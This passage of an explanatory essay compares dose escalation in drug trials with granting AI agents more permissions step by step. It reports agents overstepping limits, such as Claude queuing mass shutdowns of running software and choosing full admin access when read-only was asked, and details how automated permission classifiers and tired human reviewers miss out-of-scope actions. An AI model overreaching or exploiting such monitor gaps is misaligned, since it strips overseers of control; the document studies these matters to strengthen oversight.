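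Volunteers had first taken single doses, from 0.25 mg to 100 mg, without serious trouble. New groups then took the drug daily for ten days. The group on 20 mg a day finished safely after a total of 200 mg each. The next group took 50 mg a day. On the evening of the fifth day, after a total of 250 mg, one volunteer went into hospital in serious condition. The other five took their sixth dose the next morning, and all of them were in hospital within four days.

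A single dose twice as large and a total dose nearly as large had both been safe. The committee thought a threshold in the total dose was the most likely explanation, and wrote that it was "as if something gave way or swung suddenly". ANSM later put the threshold between 20 and 50 mg a day. At 20 mg, the body cleared each dose fast enough for blood levels to settle, but at 50 mg they were still rising after the fifth dose, probably because the body could not clear the drug any faster.

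The investigators had little chance of seeing this in advance. Under the protocol, they approved the 50 mg dose using blood levels from the 10 mg group, two steps below. They also multiplied the dose by 2.5 when they went from 20 mg to 50 mg, although they had only doubled it at the bottom of the range, where the risk was lower. The only possible warning was blurred and double vision in two volunteers on 10 mg, but nobody on 20 mg had these symptoms. European regulators revised their guideline on first trials in humans after the accident, and the new version took effect in February 2018, as *The Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry London Meeting 2018* records.

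In the Rennes trial, each group consisted of new volunteers and each volunteer's daily dose stayed the same, so the trial did not involve intra-patient escalation. It shows that starting with new participants gives no protection against harm that builds up over repeated doses at the same level.

Supervision of an agent can become saturated in much the same way. Suppose a clerk at the lamp shop can review 30 refunds a day. If the agent sends 20 a day, the clerk can keep up indefinitely. If it sends 50, the backlog grows by 20 a day and reaches 100 after five days. A one-day test at 50 would have left only 20 refunds unreviewed.

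### What an agent carries from one level to the next

An agent's stored notes are the most obvious form of carry-over. At level 3 the refund agent might write down that customers who mention a lawyer get a full refund, because the clerk once approved such a case. The note does no harm while the clerk checks every payment. At level 4 the agent follows the note without asking, and the shop blames the new level for a mistake that began at level 3.

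Long working sessions are also risky, as Yue found with her inbox. A session may run without problems until it reaches a threshold, as the Rennes trial did.

Stored credentials, such as passwords and access keys, can outlast the permission that came with them. If the shop disconnects a supplier's system but the agent has saved the password in a file, the agent can still get in even though the permission record no longer shows that access. A drug's effect can likewise outlast its presence in the blood. ANSM's *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee (TSSC)* (2016) notes that FAAH had not fully recovered 72 hours after a dose of BIA 10-2474, when the drug was almost gone from the blood. (The experts doubted that blocked FAAH caused the injuries.)

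Patients recovered slowly from pyrazine diazohydroxide, so investigators waited longer between doses. Waiting doesn't help with an agent, because its notes and keys remain. The shop has to cancel the keys, start a new session and read through the notes, deleting the bad ones. Deleting all the notes would be simpler, but it would also remove what the agent had learned about the job.

The shop can look for carry-over by sending a few refunds at level 4 to the experienced agent and a few to a fresh copy.

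| Experienced agent | Fresh copy | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Trouble | No trouble | Something has carried over from earlier levels |
| No trouble | Trouble | The fresh copy lacks something that the experienced agent learned |
| Trouble | Trouble | The level is too high, or the model has a flaw that both share |

With only a few refunds, any of these results could be due to chance, so they justify investigating further but don't support a firm conclusion. The same comparison in a drug trial would need a new patient at every dose, but a fresh copy of an agent is available in minutes.

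### Priming doses and retraining

Earlier doses can also protect a patient. CC-3, the colorectal cancer antibody described in *Protocol of a first-in-human clinical trial*, attaches to tumour cells and activates T cells, a kind of immune cell. Drugs of this type can make the immune system overreact and release dangerous amounts of signalling proteins. The reaction tends to be worst at the first exposure, so doctors often start with a small priming dose.

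In the CC-3 trial, priming begins when the fast phase ends. Each new patient first takes the last dose that caused no toxicity of grade 2 or worse. A week later she moves to the target dose, the one that ended the fast phase, and stays on it. If the safety committee is worried, it can add an intermediate dose in the second week and move the target dose to the third. The observation period then also lengthens so that it still covers the target dose.

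The results will apply only to patients who have had the priming dose. If six of them tolerate 800 micrograms, that doesn't make 800 micrograms a safe first dose. Similarly, if an agent has worked its way up to level 4 and has useful notes on the shop's policies, its good record there is a reason to keep it at level 4, but not to start a fresh copy there with an empty memory. If the shop gives the copy the same notes, it passes on their mistakes as well as the useful information.

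A priming dose is meant to make the next dose safer through the patient's own response to a small amount of the same drug. The closest equivalent for an agent is experience at a lower permission level, which adds to its memory but leaves its weights unchanged. Retraining an agent between levels, as OpenAI did with a long-running model, has the same aim but differs from priming because it changes the weights. This can alter behaviour that nobody meant to alter, in every copy that receives the update.

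By the definitions in the first table, retraining starts a new record for the weights and for the deployment. The agent's memory may survive, but nobody has tested the new weights with the old memory. The safest course is to treat the retrained agent as new and start it at a low level. It needn't repeat every level at the original pace, because its predecessor's record is still some guide, as experience with a related drug would be. Accelerated titration suits this situation well, because the shop could run one copy briefly at each level the old agent had passed and slow down at the first sign of trouble or at the first level the old agent never reached.

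## Detecting harm at each level

An operator can slow down at the first sign of trouble only if someone notices it. A month at level 4 with no recorded mistakes may mean that the refund agent made none, or that the lamp shop didn't look for them. A clean record supports a higher level only if the shop would have noticed any serious harm.

### Grades and examinations

Cancer trials check for harm on a schedule. Under *Protocol of a first-in-human clinical trial*, investigators collect 21 days of safety data at one dose before they choose the next. They grade each adverse event on a fixed scale. The National Cancer Institute tells clinical staff to record signs and symptoms as they appear, in a form that auditors can verify. Accelerated titration also counts moderate toxicity as a warning, so a trial can slow its dose increases before anyone is seriously ill.

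Operators of AI agents often check for harm less systematically than cancer trials do. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and only 20% reported logging or auditing what the agents did.

The National Cancer Institute says the newest version of the toxicity scale also addresses patients whose laboratory results were abnormal before treatment. Otherwise, the drug could appear to have harmed a patient who was already anemic. Similarly, if the lamp shop's clerks already send 2% of refunds to people who shouldn't get them, an agent with the same error rate has added no harm, but the shop can know this only if it measured the clerks' error rate first.

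### A severity scale for agents

For its August 2026 report on Claude Code, Anthropic had a model grade the harm in coding sessions from 0 to 10. The company gives examples for scores of 0, 7 and 10. The middle band, the equivalents for the refund agent and the nearest toxicity grades in the table are suggestions added here.

| Score | Anthropic's example | Equivalent for the refund agent | Nearest toxicity grade |
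|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Overwriting a scratch file | Marking a complaint as resolved by mistake | None or mild (0–1) |
| 3–6 | – | Paying $40 on a false claim, or refusing a good one | Moderate (2) |
| 7 | Deleting rows from a live company database | Paying the same fraudster until the $4,000 total is gone | Dose-limiting (3) |
| 10 | Leaking a company's entire source code | Exposing every customer's address and orders | Life-threatening or fatal (4–5) |

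A score of 7 or more would stop the agent's permissions from rising, and a score of 3 to 6 would be a warning. Simon and colleagues waited for a second moderate toxicity because the illness might have caused the first. The shop can usually tell from its logs who sent a refund, so it could act on one warning.

The cause can still be unclear if a person asked for the harmful action, so Anthropic used a second scale for how explicitly the user had requested it. If a clerk tells the agent to refund a false claim, the shop loses the same $40 as it would if the agent had made the refund unprompted, but the loss is weak evidence of how the agent would behave with less supervision.

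Graders often disagree about severity. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analyzed 20,574 real sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to what it had done. When two researchers independently graded the damage in 100 episodes, they chose the same category for 71. The AI model that graded the full set matched the researchers' final answer for only 64 of the 100. The shop should therefore write down examples for every band and have two people grade anything that might be a 7.

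### Near misses

Anthropic describes three harmful actions that its automated check stopped inside the company. One was an attempt to publish a report on a public site. In another, Claude tried to shut down programs in about 2,000 groups of running software and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. In the third, someone asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control.

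Near misses do no harm, but they show what the agent would have done if nothing had stopped it. An operator could grade each one by the harm it would have caused and record what prevented that harm. A near miss counts as a warning if the same barrier will still be there at the next level, but if the next level removes the barrier, it should count as though the harm had happened.

If the refund agent tries to send $90 and the payment company rejects it, the attempt counts as a warning, because the payment company will still enforce a cap at level 5. But a refund to a fraudster that a clerk rejects at level 3 counts as money lost, since level 4 removes the clerk's check.

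### What people catch

Claude Code can ask its user to approve each command before running it. Anthropic found that users approved 97% of these prompts but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. This suggests approval fatigue, in which people who get many requests stop reading them closely. But the difference could also arise because most commands are routine and deserve approval, while a user may reject a harmless plan because she prefers another approach.

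Frequent approval of an agent's actions is poor evidence that the agent should be given more freedom. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that people may approve actions out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving, rather than growing trust.

Anthropic also ran an experiment in which it hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while the automated check stopped 89%. Anthropic reports how often only one of the two stopped a command, and the other figures follow by subtraction.

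| | Check stopped the command | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If an objection from either the testers or the check had been enough to stop a command, together they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%. Adding a person to the check would have raised the share stopped by about half a percentage point.

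Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, although testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose. Developers whose projects are at risk may pay more attention, but the survey by Wu and colleagues gives some reason to doubt it. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help. Of those aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice, 70% often did this, compared with 43% of the others.

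People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, which tested 113 people from outside the software industry. Participants who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the agent's task, though they saw only 18 prompts, all in everyday language. In a second group, a model handled the routine actions and referred the rest to the participants, including all seven that overreached. Referral stops a harmful action only if the person refuses it, and these participants approved the seven overreaching actions 46% of the time. Some approvals may not have been mistakes, since a person might welcome an action they didn't request, such as a call to the airport.

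Approval prompts from coding agents are harder to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had set the agent to run without asking or otherwise approved its actions automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files.

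*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking a tiring reviewer about more actions can make oversight less safe. Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of when this might happen. Suppose a reviewer who sees every action stops 5% of the dangerous ones, while a reviewer who sees only a short list stops 17% of the dangerous ones on it. The second reviewer stops more dangerous actions overall if the list includes at least 30% of them, because 17% of 30% is about 5%, so even a filter that misses most dangerous actions could help.

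### How an automated check decides

Claude Code's automated check is part of a setting called auto mode, which *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists as the starting mode on every plan. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) explains how it works. Some low-risk actions, such as reading files, go ahead without review. For the others, a separate AI model called a classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the web pages and files the agent has read, which might contain hostile instructions.

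The classifier first gives a quick answer, and it is instructed to block the action if in doubt. If that answer is to block, it looks at the same material again and reasons about it before making a final decision. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes to the user.

In tests, the quick first stage missed 6.6% of real overreaching actions and blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. With the second stage added, the check blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of the 52 overreaching ones. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they leave out any harm that nobody noticed.

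In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. The planted commands in the August experiment were clearly dangerous, which may be why the check did somewhat better there. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who already reviews every action carefully.

When dangerous actions are rare, even a check with a low false-alarm rate can block more harmless actions than dangerous ones. If ten of 10,000 actions were dangerous, a check with these error rates would stop about eight of the ten and about 40 harmless ones. Five out of six blocks would be false alarms, so someone has to read the blocked actions before counting them as near misses.

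### Results from real sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved harm that scored 7 or more and that the user hadn't explicitly requested. The rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity the company tested.

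The comparison is encouraging but covers only flagged sessions. Suppose the safety systems flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions, and ten of each involved serious harm. The rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the number of harmful sessions was the same. Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic had said in March that auto mode should not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems, so the manual sessions may have included riskier work.

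Anthropic was also testing its own product, although it paid for some outside tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, supplied simulated attacks, and the check's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made improvements. Trajectory Labs tried to hijack agents with planted instructions, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so there were almost no successful attacks for the check to prevent.

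### Independent tests

Researchers outside the company have found much higher miss rates on harder cases. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which the user's aim was clear but the limits of the job were not. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that overstepped those limits. More than a third of the actions that changed something never reached the classifier. Among those that did, the classifier missed 70% of the ones that overstepped and blocked 32% of the acceptable ones.

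Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same tasks on Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. The agents' permission checks missed between 54% and 93% of out-of-scope actions, and stronger models didn't reliably do better. But 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read, so even a careful person with the same information would have had to guess.

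The researchers then added a statement of what the agent was allowed to change and resubmitted the same actions. The checks missed only 8% to 26%. When the agents repeated the whole tasks with the limits written down, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

| Test of Claude Code's check | Harmful or out-of-scope actions missed | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March: real overreaching actions | 17% | 0.4% |
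| Anthropic, August: planted dangerous commands | 11% | – |
| Ji and colleagues: ambiguous tasks | 81% | 32% of those the classifier reviewed |
| Yang and colleagues: ambiguous tasks | 54% | 37% |
| Yang and colleagues: limits written down | 8% | 2% |

The figures differ mainly because the tests measured different things. Some also come from small samples. Yang and colleagues, for example, had only 24 out-of-scope actions for Claude Code. Its check judged those actions three times, with the same requests, and allowed 13, 10 and 16 of them, so a check can block an action in one run and allow it in another.

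The lamp shop should give its permission record to the checker, so that the checker can read rules such as "refund only the card that paid." But the shop shouldn't expect improvements as large as these, because Yang and colleagues took their statements from the benchmark's answer key, and a shop's own rules will have gaps.

Written limits can miss harmful commands. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same command can be harmless in one project and destructive in another, depending on the files it uses. Of 682 tasks designed to tempt agents into harm, 14.8% ended in harm with auto mode, Claude Code's built-in check, compared with 19.7% for an agent with no approval step. These runs used different harnesses, so the check may not account for the whole difference. The researchers' own system runs each command in a sealed copy of the project and shows the checker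 what changed. When it replaced the built-in check in Claude Code, the harm rate fell to 10.0%.

The lamp shop could use the same method for changes to its order records, but not for refunds, because anything that leaves the sealed copy, such as money or a message, cannot be taken back.

### Single actions and whole sequences

Suppose one customer complains about a broken lamp ten times in a month, and the refund agent pays her $40 each time. Every refund is within the cap and follows a plausible complaint, so a clerk or classifier reviewing one refund at a time would probably approve all ten. The pattern is obvious only in a list of refunds by customer. Cumulative toxicity is similarly hard to see in a single course of treatment.

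Anthropic's check covers more than single actions in some cases. It treats a chain of joined commands as one action. When an agent gives part of its job to a helper agent, the check reviews the assignment first, because it will look to the helper like a request from the user. When the helper finishes, the check reviews everything the helper did. These reviews still don't cover sequences of actions spread over several days or sessions.

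Good results on single actions can also make a long session look safer than it is. If a check misses 17% of dangerous actions and an agent attempts five in one session, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.83⁵, or 61%, assuming the misses are independent. If the check tends to repeat the same mistake, the chance of at least one miss is lower, but several dangerous actions are more likely to get through in the same session.

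Tang and colleagues had their model read whole sessions, because a developer's objection in the eighth message may make sense only in light of an instruction in the third. They also found that 52% of sessions with at least one episode were followed by another such session on the same project, compared with 34% of sessions without any. The shop should therefore read some complete sessions, chosen at random, and when it finds a problem, it should also read the project's next session.

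### Harm that nobody reports

Even doctors who examine patients on a schedule miss much of what the patients feel. *Symptom Monitoring in Ovarian Cancer Patients Treated with PARP Inhibitors* compares patients' questionnaires with their physicians' records. The rate at which patients reported a symptom and physicians did not ranged from 13% for vomiting to 70% for joint pain. *Concordance between clinician-reported toxicities and patient-reported symptom severity in early-stage breast cancer* describes the same problem in a large trial, where doctors and patients agreed least about symptoms such as fatigue and pain, which a doctor can't observe directly.

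An operator may never meet the people its agent harms. If the refund agent rejects a customer's fair claim, she may buy her next lamp elsewhere instead of complaining. If one in 20 such customers complains, 40 wrongful refusals will produce only about two complaints.

Damage that is hard to reverse is also more likely to affect outside systems. It did so in five of the 11 episodes of this kind that Tang and colleagues studied, compared with 3% of episodes with easily reversed damage. Eleven cases are very few, and the real number may be higher, since the researchers could count an episode only if the developer objected during the conversation.

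The lamp shop therefore has to look for harm on a schedule it sets before the agent starts. A suggested schedule is below.

| When | What the shop checks | What this could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | The payment company's records against the shop's orders | Duplicate or oversized refunds |
| Every week | Refunds by customer, and five complete sessions chosen at random | Harmful patterns across many acceptable actions |
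| Every fortnight | The accounts and any disputed payments | Losses that take time to appear |
| Before each higher level | Calls to 30 customers, half of whom the agent refused | Harm that customers did not report |

Customer calls matter most for refused refunds, because a wrongful refusal makes the accounts look better than they should. The calls would not have found the strangers the agent invoiced in Bottleneck Labs' experiment, since those people had never been customers. If the refund agent gains a way to contact outsiders, the shop will need a record of everything the agent sends, kept where the agent can't edit it.

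## Deciding when to move up a level

Scheduled checks give the lamp shop a record of the refund agent's conduct, but the shop still has to decide how long that record must stay clean before the agent gets more freedom. Many people who use agents never decide this in advance. They still give their agents more freedom by turning off approval prompts or letting them run for longer.

### How permissions rise without a rule

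The best evidence on this comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a February study of Claude Code and of the company's API, through which other companies build agents on Anthropic's models. At the time, Claude Code users approved each action by default, but they could switch to full auto-approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions behind them did so in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent stopping.)

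The 99.9th percentile of turn length also rose, from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in the three months to January 2026, while a typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds.

Anthropic thinks experienced users supervise differently. Users who approve every step seldom need to interrupt, while those who have turned off the approval prompts step in when something goes wrong. The company infers a "deployment overhang" from the longer turns, meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Turns lengthened smoothly, whereas they should have lengthened suddenly with each new release if better models were the whole explanation. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

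Users may have given the agent more freedom for reasons other than its performance. Manual approval was the default, so some of the increase may come from people changing a setting they never liked. The comparison also covers only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to auto-approve from the start. Others may have tired of the prompts, since Anthropic reported in March that users approved 93% of them.

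The interruptions are also ambiguous. People most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), but 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic supports the idea of an overhang partly by comparing the longest turns with METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, although it concedes that running time and human task time aren't directly comparable. The longest turns also became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests this was because the number of users had doubled and people had returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. If so, turn length depends heavily on who is using the agent and for what.

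On the API, people supervised complex tasks less than simple ones. A person was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. A cautious rule would require more supervision for complex tasks, though approving every step of a long task is impractical. Only 0.8% of the API actions appeared irreversible, but that is about 8,000 in a sample of nearly a million.

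Agents' permissions have continued to rise. Anthropic reports that by mid-2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission prompts bypassed, and 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for typed commands. On August 14, the company began making its automated check the default for new sessions on several plans, so many agents gained independence because their maker changed a setting.

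Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that Claude took about five actions per prompt for novices and 12 for experts, across about 400,000 sessions up to April. Much of that gap probably comes from differences in the work. After adjusting for the kind of task, its value, the model and the user's occupation, each of the four steps from novice to expert added 9% to the number of actions per prompt, or about 41% in all. A user's expertise may be a good reason to delegate more, but it isn't evidence about how the agent behaves.

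### What a clean record proves

A written rule can start from a short calculation. Suppose an agent fails in a share *p* of its runs, and the runs are independent, so that one result gives no clue to the next. The chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that a clean record leaves open, with 95% confidence, is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

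For small *p*, the answer is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A limit of 1 in 1,000 therefore requires about 3,000 clean runs, or 150 days of work if the refund agent handles 20 complaints a day.

Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, apply the exact formula to a common rule of thumb, ten clean approvals, and find that the failure rate could still be as high as 25.9%. That figure is an upper limit, not the chance that the eleventh run fails, which is 1 in 12 if every failure rate was equally likely beforehand. But ten runs are too few to tell an agent that fails a quarter of the time from one that never fails.

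In this scheme, the count goes back to zero whenever the human reviewer rejects an action. The last column below assumes that the agent's true failure rate equals the limit.

| Highest tolerable failure rate | Clean runs needed in a row | Average number of approvals before the agent gets there |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 202 |
| 5% | 59 | 392 |
| 2% | 149 | 965 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 3,807 |

Taneja and Weber use the last column to show how many approvals promotion takes, but it also shows a weakness in restarting the count after a failure. An agent that fails 5% of the time should be held back under the 5% rule, yet it passes after 392 approvals on average because it can keep trying. Even an agent that fails 10% of the time would eventually complete 59 clean runs, after about 5,000 approvals, while one that fails 1% of the time needs about 81. To keep close to 95% confidence, an operator has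 to limit the number of attempts.

The formula also assumes that every failure is detected. If only a share *s* is detected, the limit after *n* runs with no detected failure is 3/(*ns*). The table takes its values of *s* from Anthropic's August experiment, in which the automated check caught 89% of planted dangerous commands and human testers caught 13.6%.

| Share of failures noticed | Limit after 3,000 apparently clean runs | Runs needed for a limit of 1 in 1,000 |
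|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10% | 3,000 |
| 89% | 0.11% | 3,400 |
| 13.6% | 0.74% | 22,000 |

With reviewers like those testers, 3,000 apparently clean runs could include about 22 failures they missed. The planted commands were obviously dangerous, so people probably notice an even smaller share of subtle mistakes.

Dependent runs weaken the evidence further. Suppose the shop's 3,000 refunds came in 300 batches of ten near-identical complaints, with each batch about a single problem, such as a faulty switch or a broken shade. If the agent treats all ten complaints in a batch alike, the shop has run only 300 independent tests, and the limit is 1% instead of 0.1%. The same problem arises when the runs come from copies of one model.

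The approvals distort the count because, as Taneja and Weber point out, a clean run under review may be partly due to the reviewer. A low failure rate per action can also add up to many failures. At a failure rate of 0.5%, an agent that takes 1,000 unsupervised actions will fail about five times on average and has a 99.3% chance of failing at least once.

Taneja and Weber think no record is long enough to let an agent take certain actions without approval. Their software sorts actions into 33 kinds and always requires approval for 13 of them, including destructive commands and access to passwords. Although a clean record makes a disaster less likely, the disaster would be just as hard to undo.

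### Why cancer trials accept so little evidence

Cancer trials raise the dose on much less evidence. If a dose causes dose-limiting toxicity in 30% of patients, there is a 34% chance (0.7³) that three patients will all avoid it. Under the full 3+3 rule, the trial would raise the dose 49% of the time. To rule out a 30% rate with 95% confidence, investigators would need nine patients in a row without dose-limiting toxicity.

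Investigators can accept this uncertainty partly because they are looking for a dose that causes serious harm fairly often. *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* gives the usual target as about 20–33% of patients, and *Systematic comparison of the statistical operating characteristics* puts the 3+3 design's target rate at roughly 17–26%.

The patients' situation is the main justification. They are severely ill, and Rogatko and colleagues note that for many of them a phase I trial is one of the few options left. The same paper cites a review of 460 trials from 1991 to 2002, in which 10.6% of the 10,402 patients assessed for a response had one. Too low a dose may waste that chance. The drug's side effects also fall on people who have consented to the risk. Patients are also scarce, since the 460 trials had 11,935 participants, or about 26 each. At that size, 3,000 patients would fill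 about 115 trials.

Little of this applies to the refund agent. A customer whose fair claim it refuses doesn't urgently need an experimental refund service, hasn't agreed to take part in a test, and gains little if the agent gets more freedom. The shop can also collect thousands of decisions while paying only to check them, which no trial can do with patients.

The excuse works better when the person taking the risk also gets the benefit. Someone who lets an agent sort her own e-mail, and keeps a backup, may reasonably promote it after a good week. The shop can accept a fairly short record when the worst outcome is a few wrong $40 refunds, since it chose to use the agent and pays for the mistakes. It should ask for more evidence before letting the agent refuse claims without review or read more private letters.

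### Published promotion rules

Several groups have proposed rules for promoting agents, but some give no numbers. Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, want autonomy to grow with "demonstrated reliability" but leave the operator to decide how much is enough.

*Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, from Amazon Web Services, describes a much more specific system, in which software scores each agent from 0 to 100 over its last 50 actions. Accuracy counts for 25% of the score, efficiency for 15%, and safety, consistency and compliance for 20% each. Every agent starts in the lowest of four tiers, where it can only read and list things. To enter a higher tier, an agent must keep its score at least five points above that tier's lower boundary throughout the 50-action window. The top tier, where agents have full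 access and their actions are reviewed only afterwards, starts at 91, so an agent must maintain a score of at least 96 to enter it.

Even if all 50 actions were clean and independent, the failure rate could still be as high as 5.8%. Most of the refund agent's actions are lookups, so its last 50 might include only a few refunds.

The weighting also lets strong results elsewhere hide a safety problem. An agent with a safety score of 80 and perfect marks for everything else could reach 96. AWS sets a separate minimum safety score to prevent this, but it doesn't say what the minimum is. It also caps the safety score according to how often people reject the agent's proposals, so that 30% rejections limit the score to 70. The cap therefore slows promotion for an agent with a careful reviewer but disappears if the reviewer approves everything. AWS partly makes up for this by slipping test cases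 with known answers into the agent's live work. It sells the tools for building such a system and reports no test results.

In Shajari's November 2026 proposal, an agent's permissions below the owner's ceiling depend on evidence that is both valid and applicable to current conditions, rather than on a fixed score or window. A trading agent's test results from calm markets may still be valid during a crash, but they no longer justify the same trading limits. Likewise, the refund agent's record from quiet weeks in September may not justify the same freedom in the December rush. The operator's policy sets the requirements for promotion, such as an observation period, a stress test, a record free of critical violations or a person's approval. In simulated trading scenarios, Shajari checked that the software cut and restored permissions as the policy required, but this can't show whether a given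 policy promotes the right agents.

Weber and Taneja, who also produced the clean-run table, made an earlier proposal in *The Digital Apprentice* (2026). It divides the agent's work into separate blocks and measures how often a person has to correct the agent in each. To move up, the agent needs a correction rate that is below a set limit and lower than it was three blocks earlier, and a person must authorize the change. Taken literally, this rule would prevent an agent that never needed correcting from moving up, because its correction rate could not fall below zero.

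Weber and Taneja warn that a low correction rate may mean the reviewer has stopped paying attention. They recommend occasionally planting test cases, which would also let an operator estimate *s*. Their pilot, with 40 to 60 prompts per condition, tested ways of scoring and improving the agent's output but not the promotion rule.

*HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a framework for teams of people and AI agents, requires an agent to complete 3, 5 or 8 work cycles with an error rate below a threshold and no critical errors before it moves up a level. This gives problems that develop slowly time to appear, but a cycle with four tasks counts as much as one with 400.

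| Rule | What it measures | Window | Who decides | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | A weighted score, with a minimum for safety | Last 50 actions | Software | No results reported |
| Shajari | Whether evidence is valid and still applies | Set by the operator's policy | Software, under the owner's ceiling; the policy may require a person | Simulated trading only |
| Weber and Taneja (June) | Share of outputs a person corrects | Separate blocks of work | A person, once the figures allow it | Promotion rule not tested |
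| Taneja and Weber (September) | Clean approvals in a row | 29 to 598, depending on the tolerable failure rate | Software, using the operator's tolerance | Approval software tested, thresholds not |
| Bara | Error rate and critical errors | 3, 5 or 8 work cycles | The team | No field test |

None of these tests shows whether agents behave well after promotion, so an operator has to choose between the rules on their logic.

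Three other proposals have features worth borrowing. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) lets an agent that repairs computer networks hold different levels of autonomy for different kinds of fault. *Soei* (2026) grants coding agents a level for one class of task at a time, and only after they pass a fixed set of tests. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) requires more test scenarios and a higher pass mark at each higher level, unlike a rule that requires 50 actions at every level.

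### A rule for the refund agent

The lamp shop could combine Taneja and Weber's arithmetic with the fast and slow phases of accelerated titration. The ladder below starts at level 3, where a clerk approves each refund, and at first the worst loss doubles with each step. The shop tolerates a failure rate of 10% when the worst loss is $400 and halves that rate whenever the worst loss doubles, so it needs more evidence to move to a level with a larger worst loss.

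| Permissions | Worst loss | Clean decisions needed first |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk approves each refund; $200 a day (level 3) | $200 | – |
| Agent acts and reports; $200 a day; two days until someone notices a problem | $400 | 29 |
| $400 a day; two days (level 4) | $800 | 59 |
| $400 a day; four days | $1,600 | 119 |
| $400 a day; eight days | $3,200 | 239 |

The shop counts decisions, including refusals, instead of actions. A decision counts only after someone has checked it, much as trial investigators wait for a course of treatment to end. Moving from the lowest level to the highest takes 446 clean decisions, or about 23 days at 20 a day, plus the time waiting for checks.

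The shop also has to decide what counts as a failure. Suppose its clerks make mistaken $40 refunds 2% of the time. If every such mistake counted, an agent as good as the clerks would have only a 30% chance of making 59 decisions without a failure. The shop could instead require that the agent make ordinary mistakes no more often than the clerks do, and restart the count only for near misses. Serious harm would stop the agent from moving up at all. At level 3, the shop grades a rejected proposal as though the agent had carried it out.

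After the first near miss, the agent stays at its current level and its count of clean decisions restarts. After the second, the fast phase ends. From then on, each step raises the daily cap by 40% and requires three times as many clean decisions, just as accelerated titration goes from one patient per level to three.

Suppose the agent reaches the $400 level and then tries to send a $90 refund, which the payment company rejects. This is its first near miss. It starts again, makes 59 clean decisions and moves up to level 4. There it tries to send a refund to a card other than the one used for the purchase, and the payment company blocks that too.

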